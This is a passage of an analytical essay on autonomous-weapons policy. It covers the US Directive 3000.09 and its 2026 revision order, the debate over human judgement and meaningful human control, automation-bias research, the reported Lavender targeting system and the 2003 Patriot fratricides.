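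The directive's history also weakens the US delegation's claim in the 2018 paper that new international standards were impractical because technology might soon make them obsolete. The Pentagon wrote general standards for testing, interfaces and training in 2012 and found their core still usable a decade later. A treaty is harder to amend than a departmental policy, which is a reason to keep its rules general but does not show that states cannot write any.

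### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on artificial intelligence in national security. It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews afterwards. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the GGE adopted its report in Geneva.

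The government missed it, at least in public. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua about a Washington Post report, stated on 27 September that the Pentagon was still revising the directive and had not published the new version. It added that several provisions of the 2023 directive resembled language that American and Russian diplomats had just succeeded in removing from the Geneva text. There was still no sign of a published replacement in early December 2026, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

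Meanwhile, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command at an initial level of readiness by 1 October.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the new directive will have to contain. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the artificial intelligence they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to fidelity to intent. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". If the Pentagon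 applied that definition strictly to each weapon in flight, a munition that nobody can contact after launch would have trouble meeting it. The words "as needed" also allow a looser reading, under which correcting the next munition might be enough.

The memorandum largely protects the commander's control from interference by suppliers, which is different from the human control that Austria and the ICRC want. It directs agencies to ensure that no commercial supplier can disable or restrict a system on which US forces depend. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures earlier in 2026 against Anthropic, which refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the memorandum places accountability for artificial intelligence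 in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators.

### When the commander intends something unlawful

A weapon that reliably carries out its commander's intent will do so even when that intent is unlawful. If a commander orders the destruction of a water plant that serves only civilians, a weapon that follows the order precisely makes the crime more certain. The strike would not be an unintended engagement, since the commander meant to hit the plant.

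The United States replies that the law still binds the commander. It insists that the commander must make the legal judgements on distinction and proportionality, and that people remain responsible for their decisions whatever weapon they use. The directive also requires everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A rifle can also carry out a murderer's intent, but that is not a reason to make rifles less accurate. Human control would not solve the problem either, because a commander with unlawful aims could control the weapon closely.

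This reply answers the charge that autonomy creates bad commanders, but not the objection that it can remove people who might refuse an unlawful order. A soldier ordered to destroy the water plant has a duty to disobey, and some soldiers will, but a munition with the plant's coordinates cannot refuse. Where a weapon replaces people who would otherwise have taken part in the attack, its fidelity to the commander's intent removes some of the chances that an unlawful intention might fail. The 2018 and 2019 papers do not answer this objection, although lawyers, planners and launch crews may still be able to object before the weapon is launched.

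### Parameters in place of purposes

Even a commander with lawful aims cannot give them to the weapon directly, so somebody has to turn them into a target profile, an area and a time limit. A weapon can stay within those parameters and still fail to serve their purpose, as happened when the munition destroyed an empty bridge after the tanks had left.

The United States answers that personnel use those parameters to decide when, where and how force occurs, without having to steer the weapon throughout. This works when the parameters closely match the purpose, as they do for a ship's automatic gun. The match is looser at the enemy headquarters. The comparison with artillery holds for a short attack there but weakens the longer the weapon stays. Artillery shells land soon after the gunners fire, and an observer can tell the gunners to stop. An autonomous weapon might patrol the same grounds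 for hours. If the garrison surrendered during that time, the law would protect its members, but they would still be inside the boundary set for the weapon.

The paper acknowledges that events after an authorisation can make an attack on an approved target unintended, for example if the two sides negotiate a ceasefire before the strike. It then cites the directive's rule that a weapon must finish within the intended time, or stop or ask for further input. That helps only if the time runs out before the ceasefire begins. If the commander allowed two hours and the ceasefire starts after one, the weapon is still within its limit, so the rule does not require it to stop or ask. The commander needs a way to call it back, or should have allowed less time.

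The US delegation's ceasefire example may support the case for human control more than the delegation intended. In the example, the strike is judged by what the commander would want when the weapon hits, and not only by what the commander wanted at launch. For a weapon that stays in the air while events change, carrying out the commander's intent in that sense can require human control, with a working radio link and a person ready to use it. The United States can accept this without contradiction, since it allows that control can be a useful means. It would still resist a rule requiring the same control over a missile whose flight lasts seconds.

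### Settings that nobody tested

Confidence that a weapon will do as its commander intends comes mostly from tests, which take place in selected conditions. Even an accurately measured error rate can be a poor guide to how the weapon will perform in other conditions.

Suppose a recognition system identifies 95 of every 100 enemy rocket launchers and mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a launcher. On a test range with 50 launchers and 50 trucks, it would typically pick out 47 or 48 launchers and no trucks. Over a valley with five launchers and 2,000 trucks, it would pick out about five launchers and ten trucks, so about two thirds of the objects it selected would be civilian, even though its error rate per truck had not changed.

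The 2019 paper has a partial answer for systems that advise a person. The United States wants the officer to consider whether the surroundings support the machine's assessment, and an officer who knew about the traffic would hesitate. When a weapon strikes on its own, no officer makes this check at the moment of decision, so someone has to consider the trucks before launch.

For those weapons, the reply has to come from the Department of Defense directive, which provides for monitoring after fielding to detect changes in the surroundings that require further tests. It also calls for systems that engineers can reprogram quickly when unintended behaviour appears. Scharre connects the monitoring rule with the brittleness of artificial intelligence, its tendency to fail when conditions differ from those it was built for. These measures help, but they often depend on somebody noticing a problem,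 and the first sign may be a strike on the wrong target. The directive's definition of failure includes decoys, other enemy countermeasures and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", and the 2023 text acknowledges that some risk will remain whenever a force uses the weapon.

The better protection is field commanders' duty to use each weapon only in ways that fit its testing and approval. If the Pentagon had tested the launcher-hunting system only where civilian traffic was light, a commander who followed that duty would keep it out of the valley. The result would be much like the limits on area and circumstances that the ICRC wants in a treaty.

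## Human judgement and human control

Human judgement is a person's reasoned assessment of whether, when and against what to use force. Human control is a person's ability to direct, limit or stop a weapon or its effects. Directive 3000.09 requires judgement, while Austria, the ICRC and many campaigners call for control. In most attacks people exercise both. For example, a pilot exercises judgement by studying a building and concluding that it is an ammunition store, and control by guiding a bomb onto it. But a person can have either without the other.

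Suppose a computer proposes targets to an operator, and no weapon fires until he presses a button. He has 200 proposals to get through in a shift. He finds nothing wrong with the first 50, and after that he presses the button as soon as each new one appears. He still has control, since no weapon fires without him, but he has stopped judging the proposals and would approve a strike on a school bus.

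A warship's crew can exercise judgement over the use of force while having little control from one moment to the next. Suppose the ship is about to enter a strait where the enemy has been firing missiles at merchant vessels. The captain reads the intelligence reports, checks the routes of airliners and friendly helicopters, narrows the sector that the automatic gun may cover, and tells the crew to switch it to automatic for 40 minutes. The gun then selects its own targets and may fire before a sailor can react, but the crew has already considered whether to use force, for how long and against what.

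Whether the crew has control depends on how broadly the term is defined. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, point out that a broad definition of human control could include designing a weapon or deciding to deploy it. They prefer a narrow one, under which an operator must be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. The crew has control in the broad sense because it set the sector and the time limit, but it has control in the narrow sense only if a sailor has time to stop the gun.

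The operator is the greater danger to civilians, so requiring a human to fire the weapon is a poor safeguard by itself. But human control is still needed because judgements go out of date. If an airliner strays into the strait after 20 minutes, the crew's earlier assessment no longer holds, and the crew needs control over the gun to act on a new one.

### Why the US standard is "appropriate" judgement

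The US directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify a level. In its 2018 working paper, the United States explained that no single level suits every weapon, type of warfare or environment. The right level may even differ between functions of the same weapon, since computers do some tasks better than people. The Congressional Research Service adds that exercising this judgement means taking part in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require operating it by hand.

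It would be hard to write a rule that fixed the level of human control. Requiring a person to approve every target might leave a ship unable to defend itself against six missiles at once, yet an operator who approved 200 proposals by reflex would comply. If a person only had to decide to switch the weapon on, the ship could defend itself, but a munition could also search for trucks over a city all day.

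A standard flexible enough to fit every weapon may not exclude any. The law of war also uses open-ended terms, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, but lawyers can test those against what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information, and a court may sometimes do so afterwards. The directive lets senior officials of the department seeking the weapon decide what is "appropriate", and there is no public record of them rejecting one.

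One official reviewing the truck-hunting munition might accept a careful decision at launch as appropriate, because the enemy will jam any radio link. Another might insist that a person approve each truck. The directive's wording supports both positions. In practice, the protection comes from the reviewers' good sense and the directive's more specific rules on testing, time and area.

### Meaningful human control

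Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and is named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out its basis in a 2016 briefing for the group. They started from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. The operator with 200 proposals therefore lacks meaningful control by their standard. The word "meaningful" makes judgement part of the definition of control, so this position is closer to the US one than the rival slogans suggest.

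The phrase also had diplomatic appeal. According to *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law (ESIL), it lets governments avoid the intractable question of where automation ends and autonomy begins. They can ask instead what kinds and levels of control people should have over weapons in general.

Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, a set of comments on a draft from the Geneva talks, calls for informed moral and legal assessments, for predictable and reliable systems whose workings people can trace and explain, and for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation. Article 36 also wants no system to change without meaningful human control. Its main complaint was that the draft did not clearly require users to understand the weapon and its potential effects in the place where they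 intend to use it.

That complaint makes sense for the munition that searches for radars. A crew can limit it to one valley for two hours, but they can only guess whether two hours is short enough and the valley empty enough unless they know which emitters will match the target profile and whether an airport in the valley uses one of them. A crew that can think through the possible strikes of one munition may also be unable to do so for 50.

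Understanding and limits improve the judgement that people make before launch. The ability to intervene, the other usual component, lets them correct it afterwards. Roff and Moyes, like the ICRC, include the potential for timely intervention, but advocates do not all give it the same weight. Under Shany and Shereshevsky's narrow definition, a munition out of radio contact is outside meaningful human control, however carefully its crew limited it. A government that puts more weight on limits could say that the same crew had enough control, so "meaningful" can be as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

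In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that the phrase "meaningful human control" had won broad support without agreement on what it requires. She wanted to keep it because an imprecise standard can attract consensus and adapt to new technology. She proposed that existing humanitarian protections should limit how loosely it could be interpreted, so that an army could not defend an unlawful strike by showing that an operator had approved it.

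### "Ultimate human responsibility" in the US Senate

On 4 June 2026, the day before the president ordered a new version of the directive, Senator Mark Kelly introduced S.4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Its official title refers to "requirements for human judgment", but its central definition combines judgement with control. The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency" to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law.

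The bill qualifies the second of these abilities with the words "when appropriate given system design". It repeats the phrase in its detailed rules on supervision, on intervention and on manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the system. Those rules also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". If a manufacturer designs a munition without a radio, the Pentagon could argue that intervention is not appropriate given the design. The manufacturer's design choices would then determine what the standard requires, even though the standard ought to limit those choices.

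| Component | Article 36 | ICRC | S.4682 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Users adequately understand the system and its potential effects in context | Users can understand, predict and explain the effects | Training and design help people understand the context; the system informs them of its status and decision logic |
| Limits on use | Types of target, duration, area and scale | Only objects that are military by nature, with limits on duration, area and scale | No specific limits on target, duration or area |
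| Intervention | Potential for timely intervention, in the 2016 briefing | Effective supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off | Where appropriate given the design |

The bill has stronger checks than the directive. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon able to select and engage targets without supervision, its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify that the weapon allows ultimate human responsibility. An independent team would first attack the system with jamming, false signals and other manipulation. Testers would have to repeat their work after a significant software update or a change in the operating environment. Under the directive, by contrast, senior policy, acquisition and military officials give final approval.

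Several provisions would also help detect operators who approve strikes by reflex. The Pentagon would have to test operators regularly on identifying targets manually, and let them report unreliable systems without fear of reprisal. Its systems would record how they selected targets and what the operators did, which could show that someone had approved a strike in two seconds. A central repository would collect cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no strike followed.

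The bill would not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision remains part of the operational design. That clause would cover a ship's automatic gun with a sailor watching it.

### Whether the law itself requires human judgement

No rule on attacks in Additional Protocol I expressly requires a person to judge each target or to control each weapon. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe two readings of the law. On the first, the law regulates effects, and armed forces may divide the work between people and machines as they like if the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves, so an attack made without those evaluations could be unlawful even if it destroyed only military targets.

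The second reading has some basis in the text, because article 57 addresses people who plan or decide on an attack. At a SIPRI workshop of 27 legal experts in November 2022, this was one of the most frequent arguments against handing legal duties over entirely to machines. Bruun and colleagues report three others:

- nobody can hold a machine accountable;
- some rules call for judgements that depend on context and that programmers cannot turn into technical indicators;
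- unlimited reliance on machines would breach the Martens clause, an old treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience where no specific rule covers them.

Winter (2020) bases the argument in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* on context. To tell civilians from combatants, Winter argues, attackers must be able to observe and recognise well, and also to exercise judgement based on awareness of the situation. A camera may correctly recognise a rifle on a man's shoulder, but whether he is a fighter on his way to an ambush or a farmer guarding his goats depends on where he is, what he is doing and what has happened there that morning.

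Lucy Suchman, a scholar of how people work with machines, had made a related argument to the Geneva talks in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*. She observed that a rule in computing is an algorithm, whereas a soldier always has to interpret a military rule in a particular situation. *Double Elevation*, an article on the philosophy of the law of war, likewise defends a law that depends on judgement in particular situations and cannot be reduced to an algorithm.

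Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught law at the US Naval War College, had replied to an earlier version of this argument from Human Rights Watch in *Out of the Loop*. They accepted that applying the law requires subjective judgement and that machines were unlikely to be capable of it for the foreseeable future. But they argued that people would still make those judgements, only earlier. Programmers and officers would make them when setting the values at which a weapon must hold fire, and a commander would do so again when ordering the weapon into a particular battle.

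Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a weapon that hunts tanks. They suggest that in intense fighting it would generally be reasonable to value an enemy tank at one civilian life, and that the weapon could be programmed not to attack if more than one civilian death was expected. If destroying a tank did not justify even one civilian death at the current stage of the war, the commander would not use the weapon, or would lower the number if the weapon's design allowed. Such limits would work like rules of engagement, restricting when the weapon could attack without replacing the commander's legal assessment.

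This answers the claim that a weapon must be able to judge for itself, but it leaves open whether a number chosen before launch can replace a judgement made at the time. A tank's value can change within minutes, depending on whether it is firing at an infantry platoon or driving away from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge the difficulty and recommend numbers that are either very cautious or adjustable. They also hold that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after the last human input. Their argument therefore implies tight time limits for a munition that flies for hours without a radio link.

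Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies more directly to critics such as Winter, whose article he cites. Wood, a philosopher of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that distinction binds the people who carry out attacks, not their weapons. An attacker can lawfully drop a bomb that cannot tell a soldier from a cleaner. On his account, the attacker exercises judgement by choosing a weapon whose strengths and failings suit the place.

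Wood also questions how much awareness the law requires. Courts and lawyers judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they acted, a principle known as the Rendulic rule after a German general tried at Nuremberg. An infantryman clearing a trench may see that an enemy is too badly hurt to fight. The pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench usually cannot, but the law does not prohibit the attack for that reason. If a pilot may attack with so little awareness of the people below, Winter's requirement seems too strong as a general rule. However, a pilot who sees a white flag must act on it, whereas a munition may record the same flag and still attack unless its programmers have trained it to recognise surrender. Wood thinks machines can reliably learn the standard gestures.

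Wood's main example is a command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. He supposes the centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone would sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol, and the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must do so because article 57 requires the attacker to choose the means that minimise civilian harm.

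The drone would cause far fewer deaths than the bomb. The harder problem is that the drone would single out the cleaner and shoot her, whereas the bomb would kill her because she was near a target. Wood answers that the drone makes no choices, so the only attack is the one the commander directs at the command centre. This argument works because the whole centre is a military objective. It would be much less convincing if the commander released the same drone to look for fighters across a neighbourhood, where no single military objective would contain the people it mistook for fighters.

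Wood and Winter disagree more about when people must exercise judgement than about whether it is necessary. Wood requires the commander to know what the weapon does badly, who is likely to be nearby and whether another weapon would do less harm. Wood's defence of the drone fails unless the commander makes this demanding judgement.

Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons on different grounds, and accept for the sake of argument that such weapons could obey every rule on attacks better than soldiers do. They argue that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of an enemy soldier who ran along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but did not feel like it. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile does not allow for such restraint, and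 might apply the law's full permission to kill to every target, all the time.

They concede that no rule of IHL clearly requires meaningful human control. They look for such a requirement in the Martens clause and, with more confidence, in human rights law, but admit that important states may reject a duty drawn from such general principles. They also allow that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. The argument applies best to weapons that attack people, since a sailor has no reason to show mercy to an incoming missile. It is weaker when a gunner shells a distant trench, because he never sees the people he might spare.

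Boulanin and colleagues take a middle position. They find that IHL has no general rule on how people and machines must share the work, but that it presupposes people can reliably foresee whether a weapon's effects would break the law, manage its operation within the rules on attacks, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. A weapon too unpredictable for this would probably be unlawful under any reading of the law.

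Two years later, Bruun and colleagues mapped views on how far armed forces may rely on machines for legal judgements. The experts at their workshop accepted, for instance, that programmers might encode "doubt" about whether someone is a civilian, as an extra safeguard alongside a person's own assessment. The United States and the United Kingdom consider that people can make the required judgements well in advance of the weapon engaging, if the technology and circumstances allow. Others want those judgements made reasonably close in time to the attack. Some participants thought that the present limits on this reliance come from the technology and not from the law, in which case they would recede as machines improved.

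The best-supported conclusion is that people must make the legal assessment before they launch a weapon. Schmitt, Thurnher and Wood all rely on that assessment when they defend autonomous weapons. Existing law gives weaker support for a duty to judge again at the moment of each strike, though the duty of precaution might require this where a person could feasibly do it.

### Whether judgement survives speed and volume

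Legal arguments for human judgement assume that people will exercise it when they have the chance. Automation bias, which psychologists have long studied, is a reason to doubt this. It is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even "in the face of contradictory evidence", as Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* puts it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to distrust a machine's advice, especially when the stakes are high.

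In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies on a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task set in a national security context, with help from a decision aid that the researchers described as either a human or an AI system, and as either highly or less competent. The researchers also varied the task's difficulty and measured each participant's knowledge of AI.

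People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course might make wary recruits overconfident. But the experiment compared different members of the public and did not follow the same people through training.

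In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers control a simulated armed drone. The volunteers saw a quick series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian, and then had to identify one of them without its symbol and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random answer, and the volunteers could change their decisions. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decisions in about two thirds of cases. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

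The experiment shows how easily people give up a correct judgement when they are unsure and a machine contradicts them, which is when an army would most need them to keep to it. It does not predict how many mistakes an army would make, because the volunteers were not soldiers, they saw each picture only briefly, and the machine's advice was random. A real targeting system would hopefully give better advice, and deferring to it would often improve the result.

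Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, found that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. They studied accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They recommend better training, design and procedures, because a user's attention depends partly on what the system displays and what the organisation rewards.

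There is some evidence that training can reduce automation bias. In May 2026, Defense One (2026) reported on a study of cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the nine-country experiment, told the publication that the results suggested training could help, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the US military. In an article on nuclear stability, Horowitz (2026) expects the bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Armies that introduce such systems quickly during a war may not have time to build that knowledge and experience.

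People can also go wrong by ignoring a machine. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. As Schmitt and Thurnher recount, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. More trust in the display could have saved the passengers. The crew lacked the time and calm to check their fears against the evidence, and a rule that merely put a person in charge would not have given them either.

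### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation that people approved targets without judging them concerns the Israeli army's Lavender system. Lavender analyses data about people in Gaza and marks those it associates with armed groups. Officers then decide whether to approve an attack, and other people carry it out. Lavender is therefore not an autonomous weapon, which would select and strike targets by itself. The case is still relevant to autonomous weapons because it shows how people may come to approve targets without judging them when a machine produces targets faster than people can examine them.

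In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that in the first weeks of the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved sweeping use of the system about two weeks into the war, after officers had checked a sample of several hundred names and found it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, dealt with dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

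According to these sources, the 20-second check mainly served to confirm that the person Lavender had marked was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. It could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not two other kinds of error the sources reported, in which the system marked civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled a militant's, or men with the same name as a militant. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been on it by mistake, though not everyone on the list became the target of a strike.

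The officers also said that the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant that Lavender marked, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. Schmitt and Thurnher would program similar numbers into a weapon, but they wanted a commander to ask whether the number suited the circumstances. An officer who applies a standing allowance to dozens of targets a day has little opportunity to do that.

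The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It said its procedures required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that the target met the definitions in international law and in the army's own rules. It also denied having a policy of killing people in their homes and said it assessed proportionality for each strike.

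Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures against the army's records. But several sources independently described the same routine, and the army's reply deals mainly with what its procedures required. Officers under pressure may have followed a much shorter routine than the written one. If the officers' account is accurate, they had control in the sense that they could reject any name, but they exercised very little judgement.

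Twenty seconds may be enough for an officer to confirm a strike on a missile battery that analysts have watched for a week. But according to the sources, officers using Lavender did not have to examine the intelligence used to select a person, so the short check was often the only human assessment of whether that person was a militant. How often officers rejected a name, and on what grounds, would be a better measure of their judgement than the time they spent on it.

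## What counts as an unintended engagement

Lavender reportedly marked some people by mistake because they shared a name with a militant. If a US weapon struck the wrong man because of a similar error, the Pentagon would class the strike as an unintended engagement. That term is the closest US policy comes to measuring whether a weapon has carried out its commander's intent.

The Department of Defense defined "unintended engagement" in the glossary of Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reworded the definition in 2023. Both versions cover force that hits people or objects nobody intended to target, as well as some collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians or civilian objects around a lawful target.

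| Part of the definition | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The force | Force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" | Force "against persons or objects" |
| Whose intention counts | "Human operators" | "Commanders or operators" |
| Collateral damage | "Unacceptable levels" that exceed what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow | The same |

The 2023 wording still appears to be in force. A week after the president ordered a revision in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the danger a rapid update could pose to US servicemembers, allies and partners. He asked how the department would offset any cut in testing or in people's ability to exercise judgement.

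The seemingly minor changes made in 2023 alter what counts as an unintended engagement. Suppose a munition dives at a school bus and misses, harming nobody. Read literally, the 2012 definition did not cover this because no damage resulted, but the 2023 definition does because the munition used force against the bus. This is an improvement because engineers can learn as much from a near miss as from a hit.

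The older 2012 wording also covered too much. One broken window in a house next to a targeted ammunition depot would have counted as an unintended engagement, because nobody intended to target the house. This made the separate clause on unacceptable collateral damage redundant. The word "against" in the newer wording limits the main part of the definition to whatever the weapon attacked.

Adding commanders to the definition creates a new ambiguity. If an operator defies orders and fires on prisoners, the operator intended to hit them but the commander did not. The definition could be read to count this strike as unintended because one of them did not intend it, or to exclude it because one of them did.

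### Hitting the right object for the wrong reason

On 24 March 2003, in the first week of the Iraq war, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radar missile at a radar that had locked on to the aircraft. The radar belonged to an American Patriot air-defence battery, and the missile damaged it but hurt nobody. The pilot aimed at that radar and hit it, so in one sense the result was intended, but the pilot had meant to hit an Iraqi radar.

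In its 2018 working paper, the United States cites accidental attacks that kill civilians or friendly forces as examples of unintended engagements. Many such attacks hit what the attacker aimed at, so the examples make sense only if intention includes what the attacker believed the target to be. A weapon that works perfectly can therefore produce an unintended engagement. For example, if intelligence officers mistook a wedding hall for a command post and a guided bomb destroyed it, the commander would not have intended to attack a wedding hall, even though the bomb hit its target.

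The directive distinguishes an unintended engagement from a "failure", which it describes as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended or designed. A munition that falls into a field without exploding has failed but has not engaged anything. Human Rights Watch noted that the department repeated its list of possible causes of failure in 2023. The list includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and faults in the weapon.

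The 2018 paper also mentions sabotage. If an enemy hacker takes over a munition and turns it on the crew that launched it, the engagement is unintended even though the hacker intended it, because only the intentions of the American commanders and operators count.

The paper's example of an attack after a ceasefire stretches the definition further. The weapon hits the target that the commander approved, but the reason for attacking it has gone. The United States limits the example to "significant changes to the factual context" between approval and strike. Without a limit like this, a commander who regretted an embarrassing strike could call it unintended. The limited example could still cover the munition that destroyed an empty bridge after the enemy's tanks had left.

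### Three ceilings on collateral damage

The clause on collateral damage names three limits, which can differ for the same attack. Suppose an ammunition depot is important enough that a strike expected to kill up to ten civilians would be lawful. The rules of engagement require a general's approval for any strike likely to kill more than three, and the commander has told the crew that no civilians may be killed. The strike kills two civilians. It is lawful and within the rules of engagement but exceeds what the commander was prepared to accept. On the most natural reading, the damage has to be consistent with all three limits, so the strike is an unintended engagement.

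The three limits do not all work the same way. Whether an attack is proportionate under the law depends on the harm the attackers expected, while whether it follows a commander's instruction that nobody should die depends on what actually happens. If five members of a family died while sheltering, unknown to the attackers, in the depot's cellar, the attackers may have complied with the law, provided they had made every feasible check, but the result would still be contrary to the commander's intent. Counting this as an unintended engagement suits the Pentagon's purpose, since the people who test and improve weapons need to know about every bad result, even when nobody is to blame.

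The same reading gives a misleading result when the commander knowingly accepts unlawful damage. Suppose the commander accepts 100 civilian deaths to destroy a single parked lorry. The damage goes far beyond what the law allows, so the strike meets the definition of an unintended engagement, even though the commander foresaw the deaths. If damage had to exceed all three limits to count, the strike would fall outside the definition, but so would the two deaths at the depot that the commander had forbidden.

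### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented unintended engagements by a highly automated weapon are those of the Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

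A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in May 2004, found several contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were very broad, because they reflected the many types in the world and not the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, apparently without the aircrew knowing.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of what was in the air.
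- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had done little to help them recognise false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

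In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It judged the system a success against Iraqi missiles, but found that electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked poorly, that parts of the air-defence network shared too little information, and that the Patriot was too automatic for the war in Iraq. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low rate of misclassification could lead to deaths. The panel wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

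The two losses also show why pressing a button is weak evidence of human judgement. The person who decided to fire at the Tornado had little to go on except the computer's classification, and on Scharre's account nobody decided to fire at the F/A-18. Better training, the remedy the United States stressed in 2018, might have helped, but it would not have narrowed the computer's criteria or delivered the missing communications equipment.

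The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) notes that hacking, software errors and unexpected interactions with the surroundings already threaten automated systems. If operators of future systems could not step in to end an engagement, the same problems might kill more civilians or friendly troops.

### No such category in the law of war

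IHL has no category of unintended engagement. Its rules concern what attackers aim at, what harm they should expect and what precautions they can take, so both intended and unintended strikes can be lawful or unlawful.

| | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | A warship's automatic gun destroys the incoming missile that its crew meant to stop | A commander sends a munition into a crowded market to terrorise a town |
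| **Unintended** | A Patriot crew shoots down an allied Tornado | A US gunship destroys a hospital in Kunduz that its crew has mistaken for a building held by the Taliban |

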